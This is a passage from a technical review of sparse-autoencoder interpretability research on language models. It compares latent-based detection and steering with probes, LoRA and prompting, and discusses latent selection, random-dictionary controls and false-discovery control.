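A classifier only reads a model's activations, whereas steering adds a direction to them or fixes one latent at a chosen value to move the model's output toward a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests detection and steering on the same concepts, and SAEs did poorly at both. Researchers disagree about how much of this was due to the dictionaries, because the result depends heavily on which latent is chosen to represent each concept.

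### How AxBench makes and scores its tests

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE latents with short descriptions. A language model wrote each description after seeing texts on which the latent was active, a procedure called automatic labelling. Wu and colleagues used 500 descriptions for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

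A language model wrote the texts for each concept by answering ordinary instructions, working the concept into some answers and leaving it out of others. Each concept has 144 training texts, half of which contain it. The detection test uses new texts and adds harder negatives, which contain related words in a different sense. A detector scores every token, and the highest token score becomes the score for the whole text. The earlier pooling experiments showed that taking the maximum suits latents well, so this rule doesn't put the SAE at a disadvantage.

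In the steering test, the model answers instructions that have nothing to do with the concept while a method pushes it toward the concept. A language model then judges each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{score}=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

The score is 0 if any rating is 0, so the strength of steering matters a great deal. Steering too weakly leaves the concept out, and steering too strongly produces babble. Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, using five instructions to pick it and another five to score it.

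Wu and colleagues used the SAE latent's value to detect the concept and added its decoder direction to steer. The difference of means and a linear probe each learned a direction from the 144 texts. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small added matrices while leaving its original weights unchanged. The prompting method put a prompt asking for the concept, written by a language model, before the instruction. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. The table gives averages over the two models and their layers.

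| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.955 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The detection test is fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so most of the test can be solved from vocabulary alone. The methods differ much more on steering, and the linear probe shows that a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept but nearly useless for making the model produce it.

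### Testing a latent against its label

In the main comparison, Wu and colleagues took each concept from a latent's automatic label and tested that latent, rather than searching the dictionary for the one that best fitted the concept.

Suppose a latent is active on the word "tree" in any context, but the labelling model saw only examples from gardening sites and labelled it "references to apple orchards". AxBench then generates answers about apple orchards. Many of them never use the word "tree", and some of the negatives do, so the latent scores badly. The wrong label doesn't affect the difference of means, because it is learned from the generated texts, which really are about apple orchards. The dictionary might contain a good orchard latent elsewhere, but the test wouldn't evaluate it.

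The second SAE row in the table shows the effect of choosing latents with labelled data. For each concept, Wu and colleagues computed every latent's AUC on the training texts and kept the best one, which is a classical filter. With the same dictionary, this raised the AUC on the test texts from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to the difference of means. As a rough estimate, if a well-matched latent scores 0.917 and a badly matched one scores 0.5, an average of 0.695 would mean that fewer than half of the labels fitted their latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the labels limits the SAE's results.

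The remaining gap still favours the cheap method, much as in the study of 113 datasets.

The same filter did not improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Bad labels therefore can't be the only reason SAEs steered badly.

### Reading a concept and producing it

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation. A latent may be active when a concept appears in the input yet have little effect on what the model writes next. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a layer-8 latent is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat "school school school", as if each previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a layer-22 latent that promotes the word "hair" produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

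To find latents of the second sort, they first multiply the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for the next token. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. They then amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and see whether the model really does favour those tokens. If the best-placed of the 20 has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

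$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

with and without the amplification, and the difference is the latent's output score. This needs no labelled texts. It took about 6 seconds per latent on one A40 graphics processor, which is cheap for a shortlist. For all 131,072 latents of one of the wider Gemma Scope dictionaries, it would come to about nine days.

Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 when steering Gemma 2 9B on the AxBench concepts. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. In the original benchmark, LoRA scored 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers, and prompting scored about 1.07.

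They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over the published SAE scores, which were 0.191 and 0.140. But their unfiltered scores were already much higher than the published ones, perhaps because they used a different judge model and different instructions. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase was present before any filtering. They took the other methods' scores from the original paper, so those scores don't include any benefit from the new judge and instructions.

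The filter also drops concepts, and the average covers only the latents that remain. If a fifth of latents have a steering score of 0.7 and the rest have 0.05, the average is 0.18. Keeping only the best fifth raises the average to 0.7 without improving any latent, and it leaves four in five concepts with no latent. LoRA's average still covers all 500 concepts, including the hard ones.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) deal with this by plotting the average score against coverage, the share of concepts kept. They built an agent that tests what activates a latent and what the latent promotes, and describes the two separately. Among 215 latents whose descriptions both passed its checks, 70.7% promoted something different from what activated them. One activates on text about tourism and promotes names such as Malibu and Puglia. Its label would be "tourism", and an AxBench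 judge looking for tourism might or might not accept an answer that keeps mentioning Malibu.

They then used the descriptions to choose latents for 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The area under the curve was 23.2% larger than without filtering and 30.5% larger than with the output score. The output score therefore did about 6% worse than no filter, so its success on the 9B model may not carry over to other settings.

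### Interpretable dictionaries and useful ones

If labels are the problem, SAEs whose latents are easier to label should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three models. The SAEs covered five designs at six levels of sparsity, and each had about 16,000 latents. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which unseen texts would activate it. They followed AxBench to test steering, using 100 latents from each SAE.

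Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This is the share of SAE pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. So the more interpretable of two SAEs is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The relation was stronger for very sparse dictionaries. With about 50 latents active per token, the correlation was 0.54, and with 520 or 820 active there was no clear relation. These comparisons are between whole dictionaries, so a user can't infer from them whether the better-described of two latents in the same dictionary is the better one to steer with.

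Choosing latents by their effect on the output made a larger difference. Wang and colleagues amplified each latent and measured how much sharper or flatter the model's next-token probabilities became:

$$C_k=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j$$

The sum runs over the $k$ most probable tokens. They favoured latents that changed $C_k$ most in either direction, without asking which tokens gained.

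| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The last row probably overstates performance somewhat, because several groups of latents were tried for each SAE and only the one that steered best was kept. As with the output score, the average excludes the latents that the filter rejected. An SAE's interpretability didn't predict how much it gained from the selection (correlation −0.069).

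### Matching latents to tags on forum posts

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses tags that people gave their own posts instead of automatic labels. The posts come from 11 forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, on subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports. A post might be tagged "baseball" and "mlb", for example. With these tags, the task becomes ordinary feature selection with about 131,000 candidate variables and one outcome per tag.

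For each post, they compute the share of tokens on which a latent is active, and predict the tag if this share exceeds a threshold. They compare the predictions with the real tags using a calibrated version of the F1 score:

$$F_1^{c}=\max_{\tau}\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+w\,FP+FN},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives at threshold $\tau$, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. Ordinary F1 has $w=1$ and tends to be higher for common tags, which makes scores for different tags hard to compare. The weight $w$ corrects for this by adjusting F1 to what it would be if every tag appeared on a share $\pi_0$ of posts. With $\pi_0$ set to 0.001, false positives lower the score sharply.

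Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". At a low threshold, a latent picks out 80 of them and 99 other posts. At a high threshold, it picks out 40 of them and no other posts. Ordinary F1 is 0.57 in both cases. With the calibration, $w$ is about 10, which lowers the score at the low threshold to 0.14 and leaves the score at the high threshold at 0.57. The high threshold suits these data because users leave out tags for subjects they mention only in passing. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe several times without having "Europe" as a tag.

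Jørgensen and Hansen further shorten the list by dropping tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropping latents with an output score below 0.001, and keeping the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. To steer, they fix the latent at one of 20 values. They choose the value separately for each pair by repeated cross-validation on 20 instructions, so that the instructions used to choose a value aren't also used to score it.

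They tested Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. They had developed the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums are a fairer test of whether it generalizes. On several forums, the steered answers scored about 0.6, similar to LoRA's score in AxBench, where SAEs scored less than 0.2. Prompting still scored clearly higher than steering.

Most of the gap between the SAE and prompting disappeared when only the concept rating was counted. The SAE lost points mainly for fluency and following the instruction. A model steered with a "China" latent wrote a guide to Beijing when asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It got full marks for the concept but 0 for following the instruction, and so 0 overall. A model steered with an "alcohol" latent did better, scoring 1.5, when it correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then advised the reader to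 drink responsibly. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of controlled damage to the model.

The judge made mistakes too. A model steered with a "cavalry" latent was asked to make "The chicken is ready to eat" less ambiguous. It began its answer with a hungry horse, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

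For most forums, the whole experiment apart from training the dictionaries takes less than 24 hours on a single node of H100 data-centre GPUs. Some of the smaller ones fit on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card.

### LoRA did not take the same test

Jørgensen and Hansen copied LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested LoRA on producing concepts described by automatic labels, often long and odd ones. They tested the SAE on producing short, familiar tags such as "dinosaur" and "poster". When they reran prompting on these tags, prompting's score clearly rose. This suggests that the tags are easier concepts, in which case LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too.

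The layers also differ slightly, since AxBench used layers 20 and 31. Concept selection is a bigger problem, because the SAE's concepts were the 50 best matches from each forum. No similar selection removed the concepts on which LoRA performed badly, and nobody tuned LoRA on the tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen also say, incorrectly, that AxBench used a single strength for all latents, and they treat their own tuning for each latent as an improvement. Wu and colleagues state that they already chose the strength for each concept in AxBench. The new experiment tunes more carefully, with 15 instructions for each choice instead of five, but this is a much smaller change than the one Jørgensen and Hansen describe.

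The experiment supports the claim that some latents steer several times better than AxBench's average suggested. To establish whether SAEs match LoRA, someone would still have to train LoRA on the tagged posts and score both methods on the same tags, including those for which the SAE has no good latent. That comparison should also include the difference of means, which could be computed from the same posts and which beat the SAE in AxBench with a tiny fraction of the computation. The SAE method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs, so the good result is so far limited to one model and one suite of SAEs.

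### How much the choice of latent explains

To test the effect of latent choice, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 latents drawn at random from Neuronpedia, following their own procedure and using the automatic labels as concepts. The scores were close to those in AxBench. Their instructions, tuning and judging therefore don't explain the improvement, so the remaining explanation is the latents and the concepts paired with them.

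To separate these two effects, they steered with the latents their method had chosen but judged the answers against the old Neuronpedia labels. These latents still did better than random ones, even when the selection had not used the output score. Matching latents to human tags evidently finds latents that steer well, and easier wording can't account for all of the gain. Removing the output score altogether reduced performance only modestly, so most of the gain seems to come from matching latents to the tags, which is a classical supervised filter.

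This is hard to reconcile with AxBench, where choosing latents with labelled texts didn't improve steering at all. The most likely reason is that the two studies selected latents differently. Wu and colleagues had to choose a latent for every concept on their list, even when the best match was poor, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches among all latents and tags. Jørgensen and Hansen also note that popular tags may help, since SAEs favour common concepts.

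A simple supervised selection step closes about nine tenths of the SAE's deficit in detection. In steering, selection accounts for a good part of the improvement, but an unknown share comes from leaving out difficult concepts. No selection rule has made SAEs steer as well as a prompt.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best rule for steering either. An SAE often splits one concept among several latents, and those whose directions resemble a trained probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, so a strict cut-off can discard useful ones. *MAxBench* (2026), a later benchmark, scores every latent by how well it separates activations with a concept from activations without it. It also tests the top few latents as a group,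 since a single latent may cover only part of a concept.

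## Trained dictionaries against random ones

A selector with tens of thousands of latents to choose from may find a decent match for a concept even in a bad dictionary, so a good match alone doesn't show that training gave the dictionary something worth finding. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares trained SAEs with SAEs that have some parts frozen at random values. It begins with artificial data, where the right answer is known.

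### Recovering planted directions

They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their settings matched the data exactly. One measure of success was explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert z-\mathbb E[z]\rVert^2}$$

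On one measure, an SAE scores 0 if it always returns the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The other measure was the share of planted directions that the dictionary recovered. A planted direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to some decoder direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the two directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

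In the first test, all the directions were equally common. Three recent designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK found 3. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to recover them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it fixes the number of active latents on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch.

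In the second test, which was closer to real text, the most common direction appeared in about 1 input in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

The frequencies explain much of this gap between the two measures. In this distribution, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions. The SAE's loss creates this bias towards common, strong concepts, which matters most to someone looking for a rare one.

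These directions also appeared independently of one another, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated concepts, TopK again recovered the directions best.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Nobody has the true list of directions for a real language model, so the comparison there relies on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of control alongside ordinary SAEs. The frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions, while the encoder learns when to use each one. The frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training can adjust only each latent's threshold and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can move each direction, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at or above 0.8, which limits the turn to 37 degrees.

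The main experiments used SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. The controls went through the same training, so they don't save computation.

For probing, a filter ranked the latents by difference of means, and a classifier used the top one or the top five. The editing test measures whether one fact can be changed without changing related facts. For example, copying some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" is meant to make the model place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. A mask trained for this task selects which latents to copy. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

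| BatchTopK SAE, L0 of 160 | Explained variance | Probe accuracy, one latent | Probe accuracy, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The interpretability test measured how well automatic descriptions of 200 randomly drawn latents predicted which texts activated them. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 70%.

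No single control comes close to the trained SAEs on every test, although the paper describes the controls as matching them. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest on explained variance, interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder comes closest on both kinds of probe. Across two layers of Gemma, one layer of Llama 3 8B and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons using one-latent probes and in 20 of 30 on editing. The results support a narrower conclusion, which Korznikov and colleagues also draw, that a good score on these tests isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful directions.

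With five latents per probe, the best control in each setting trailed the trained SAE by 3–8% of the SAE's accuracy. In the setting with the widest gap, accuracy was 0.900 for the trained SAE and 0.829 for the best control, so the control made about 70% more errors. The better version of the frozen encoder trailed by 9–14%. The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for probing, because a probe reads only the encoder's output, and in every other control training shapes what each latent responds to.

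The editing test provides little evidence outside layer 12. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails completely on the intended fact but leaves all the other facts alone. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the controls scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

The soft-frozen control is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its directions being able to reach a similarity of 1 with a given concept is practically zero. But a direction doesn't have to match a concept exactly to be useful. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction $w$ is almost perpendicular to a concept's direction $v$, and training could turn it into

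$$d=0.8\,w+0.6\,v$$

A decoder direction can satisfy the constraint and still have a similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Without training, even the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore still learn a lot, so its good scores are weak evidence that random directions are enough. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31. The tighter limit lowered explained variance to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681, while the one-latent probing score fell only slightly, to 0.637.

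The controls did well against TopK SAEs too. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success with planted directions was an artefact of the artificial data. But they argue elsewhere that the scores can't distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because TopK might have found better directions in the real model without scoring higher.

A different control is to randomize the language model and train the SAE normally. Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs produce seemingly interpretable latents even from transformers with random weights. Such latents can't reflect anything the model learned, so they presumably come from patterns in the text.

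### What a search through random latents finds

Suppose first that none of the latents is related to the concept. In a sample of $n$ texts, each latent will still have some correlation with the label by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. A selector picks the latent with the largest correlation, which will be higher than that of a typical latent. The table gives the expected absolute value of that largest correlation in this case.

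| Labelled texts | One latent | Best of 2,304 | Best of 73,728 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With 200 texts, a search through a full-sized dictionary would find a correlation of about 0.31 by chance alone. This estimate assumes that the latents are independent and their values roughly normally distributed. Real latents are mostly zero and often overlap, so the exact number would differ.

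If a latent has the highest correlation only by chance, its correlation falls to around zero on new texts. The size of the highest chance correlation depends much more on the number of texts than on the size of the dictionary. With 200 texts, making the dictionary 32 times as large raises it only from 0.26 to 0.31.

A random dictionary can also contain, by chance, a latent that keeps predicting the concept on new data. The dictionary's directions are not exactly perpendicular to the concept's, so each latent carries a little real information about it. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021. Most latents are therefore nearly useless, but the best of 73,728 will have a similarity of about 0.09.

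To see what that is worth, suppose a concept moves activations by six standard deviations along its own direction, and that everything else is noise of equal size in every direction. A detector with similarity $c$ to the concept sees a shift of $6c$ standard deviations. If half the texts contain the concept and we put the threshold halfway between the two groups, the accuracy is

$$\Phi(3c)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A perfectly aligned detector is 99.9% accurate. A typical random latent has a similarity of about 0.017 and an accuracy of 52%, which is little better than guessing. The best one reaches 61%. A probe that combines the best five gets a similarity of about 0.19, because the five contributions add up while their noise is nearly independent, and its accuracy is 71%.

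The search has turned many nearly useless variables into a moderately good classifier, which will work on new texts because the alignment is real. The frozen encoder's accuracies of 64% and 73% are close to these figures, but partly by coincidence, since the shift of six was arbitrary. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than others. A concept that lies along one of the dominant directions will show up in many random latents.

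With five latents, the frozen encoder achieved between two thirds and four fifths of the trained SAE's margin over guessing (50%), and training accounts for the rest. Guessing is therefore too low a baseline for a probe on selected latents.

This explanation doesn't apply to the interpretability scores, since the latents in that test were a random sample. A latent can be easy to describe because texts with similar activations along any direction tend to have similar content.

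### Reasoning latents and cue words

A selector can also go wrong with a properly trained dictionary, if the texts with and without the concept differ in some simpler way. Several research groups have looked for "reasoning" latents by comparing texts in which a model works through a problem with ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested what such latents respond to. The ICML machine-learning conference published the study under the title *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

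They covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, including two Gemma 3 models and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. They recorded each latent's highest value over the tokens of each text. They ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average on reasoning texts and the average on ordinary texts, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. This ranks erratic latents lower than a plain difference of means would. They kept the top 100 in each combination.

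To test whether latents track reasoning, researchers took the words and short phrases that most activated each latent and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. A latent that tracks reasoning shouldn't respond much to a stray "wait" in a recipe. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the latents showed a statistically significant rise in activation of at least 0.2 standard deviations. That is a low threshold, especially since each latent was tested with several kinds of insertion and only the strongest response counted. In the main results, activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations in 23–66% of the latents.

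Ma and colleagues then gave up to 20 of the remaining latents in each combination to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each latent, Gemini guessed what it detected and tried to show that it did not detect reasoning. Gemini wrote texts that imitated the style of reasoning but contained none, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that begins with "Okay, the biggest issue". It also paraphrased real reasoning. An imitation counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the latent's highest original activation, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than a twentieth. None of the 248 latents passed as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

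The loss function may encourage this. Ma and colleagues model a reasoning text's activation as a fixed cue plus a part that varies with the wording and spans many directions. Suppose each part has size 1, the varying part covers 400 directions, and the penalty lowers every latent by 0.1, stopping at zero. The cue shrinks to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its squared size. The varying part averages about 0.05 in each direction, so it keeps about 1%. A sparse code can therefore preserve a cue such as the word "wait" and lose most of the rest, even if the dictionary contains every relevant direction.

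But the contrast between the two sets of texts would also cause trouble without an SAE. A filter that ranked words instead of latents would still select "wait", because the word does separate the two sets. Ma and colleagues tested only single latents chosen by such contrasts, and they say that reasoning might be spread over many latents.

They also steered Gemma 3 12B with its three top-ranked latents. They describe the effects as minimal or slightly harmful, but accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one latent and to 20.2% with another. Steering clearly affected the model, but we can't tell from these drops whether any of the latents represents reasoning, since steering strongly in almost any direction can damage a model's answers.

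### Matching symbols without a search

If much of a random dictionary's success comes from picking the best latents, it should do worse on a task that uses all of them at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies such a task, which is to find the counterpart in one system of a symbol in another. Some tests match theorems in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to the same theorems in an older system such as Metamath. Others match the columns of two tables or the terms in two databases.

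They ran each symbol through Gemma 2 9B, encoded its activations with an SAE of 131,072 latents and averaged the codes. They then multiplied each latent by a weight that depends on its rarity:

$$\mathrm{idf}_j=\max\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+n_j}\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of symbols in the collection and $n_j$ is the number that activate latent $j$. The formula comes from text search, where it reduces the influence of common words like "the". The method ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between their weighted codes and the query's code, and it needs no labelled pairs.

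As a control, the researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions and set one threshold for all latents, so that about as many were active per token as in the SAE. They added this control after obtaining their main results, but wrote down beforehand that the claim about learned latents would stand if the SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. They ended up making 17 comparisons, and the SAE was ahead on 16 and tied on matching C# programs.

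The score in the table is the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the right candidate comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

| Task | Raw activations | Random, unweighted | Random, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.156 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| YAGO to Wikidata | 0.860 | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.872 | 0.962 |
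| Russian to English terms | 0.644 | 0.448 | 0.542 | 0.252 | 0.765 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.454 | 0.429 | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.464 |

The trained dictionary helped only with rarity weighting. Without it, the SAE did worse than the random dictionary on Metamath and on the Russian terms. A few latents that are active almost everywhere dominated the unweighted codes. One of them, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of tokens in a large collection of general text. Rarity weighting can remove such a latent because the SAE has concentrated the common signal in it. In a random dictionary, that signal is spread across many latents, so reweighting can't remove it.

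This comparison is the clearest evidence here that training adds something random directions lack. The control was not perfectly matched, because half the tokens activated 50 or fewer random latents, although the average was about 123, and 11% of the random latents never activated in the sample used to set the threshold. But random latents, with or without weights, scored below the raw activations on almost every task, so it is hard to attribute the SAE's lead to sparsity and weighting alone.

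Yang and colleagues also tried simpler ways of removing common signals from raw activations. One was whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It matched the SAE on the two database tasks but scored well below it on Metamath, at 0.465. On the programs, word counts with the same kind of rarity weight scored slightly higher than the SAE, at 0.468. The SAE's advantage was largest where the two notations looked least alike.

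### Latents that reappear in larger dictionaries

If training finds something real, separate training runs should find some of the same things. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that every activation is a sparse sum of directions from one fixed list. They call the items on the list atoms, and prove that a dictionary too small to hold the whole list still recovers the commonest atoms, if its sparsity setting is right and its error is close to the lowest possible. Under their conditions, a dictionary of size $m$ recovers atom $i$ when

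$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain the atom, the atoms are in order from commonest to rarest, and $C$ is a constant. The sum covers the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. If those are rare enough in total, the common atoms are safe. A larger dictionary has a smaller remainder and should recover what a smaller one found, plus some rarer atoms.

In one study, researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. For random directions in a space this large, the best match would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08, so coincidence can't explain the result. Common latents were more likely than rare ones to have matches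 in the larger SAEs. Even SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions.

Researchers had often reported that a broad latent in a small SAE splits into narrower ones in a larger SAE. Peng and colleagues found that one such broad latent, for words beginning with "a", became less accurate as the dictionary grew but recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents, so an overly strict sparsity limit may have caused the splitting.

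These results fit the second planted-direction test surprisingly well. Korznikov and colleagues count it as a failure that SAEs recovered only the most common directions, but the theory of atoms predicts that common directions will be recovered first. The first test is harder to reconcile with an optimistic view of SAEs, because three of the four designs found almost none of the directions even though the dictionaries had room for all of them. The theorem applies to dictionaries with nearly the lowest possible error, which ordinary training may not produce.

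Persistence across sizes also doesn't show whether latents are stable across random seeds. Peng and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learned different latents. Both findings could be true if common latents reappear in every run and rare ones depend on the starting weights. Peng and colleagues' main experiments varied the size and the training data, not the seed, so they don't test this explanation directly.

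The LASSO has a similar weakness when variables are strongly correlated. Suppose two columns have a correlation of 0.99, and in our sample their correlations with the outcome are 0.52 and 0.51. After scaling the columns and the outcome to length 1, the LASSO gives the second column a weight of exactly zero for every penalty $\lambda$ between about 0.005 and 1.04. In another sample from the same population, the two correlations could easily be reversed, and the LASSO would then keep only the second column. Its predictions would hardly change, but the list of selected variables would. If the columns are identical, any split of the weight between them gives the same loss, so the software's choice is arbitrary.

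Different solutions can fit almost equally well with both an SAE and the LASSO, but the SAE is less stable. Apart from exact ties, the LASSO has one best solution for a given dataset and penalty, whereas an SAE's latents can change with the random start. The LASSO's rejected columns also remain in the table, so an analyst can see when one nearly duplicates a column it kept. To find out which SAE latents are repeatable, the analyst has to train a second dictionary and match its directions to the first. At the size Korznikov and colleagues used, each extra dictionary would take another 12 hours on an A100, whereas refitting a LASSO on resampled rows usually takes very little computation.

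## Controlling false discoveries among latents

A search through a whole dictionary runs one statistical test per latent, so it has the same multiple-testing problem as a search through thousands of genes. If none of 32,768 latents is related to the outcome, about 1,600 will still pass at the 5% level. If 500 are related and all 500 pass, about 2,100 latents will pass in total, and roughly three quarters of them will be false discoveries.

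One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A latent then needs a p-value below 0.0000015, where the p-value is the chance of getting such a strong result if the latent is irrelevant. This makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it also rejects many latents that have a weak but real relation to the outcome. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, tolerates some errors in exchange for a longer list. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and takes the longest list of $k$ latents whose largest p-value is at most

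$$\frac{q\,k}{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the target FDR. With a target of 10%, a list of 100 latents out of 32,768 needs p-values of at most 0.0003. Chance alone would put about 10 irrelevant latents below that level, which is 10% of the list.

The procedure needs valid p-values, which are hard to get when a model contains many variables. In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) simulated 500 rows and 200 variables with an outcome unrelated to any of them. The standard formula for logistic regression gave an irrelevant variable a p-value below 5% in 17% of the simulations. Testing each variable by itself avoids this problem but changes what is being tested, because an irrelevant variable can then get a low p-value just by being correlated with a relevant one.

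### Copies as a control group

Candès and colleagues avoid p-values by giving every variable an artificial copy, called a knockoff. They count a variable as irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. By this definition both XOR variables are relevant, although neither is informative alone. But if two latents always have the same value, both count as irrelevant, since neither adds information once the other is known. This matters for SAEs because they often split one concept among several latents.

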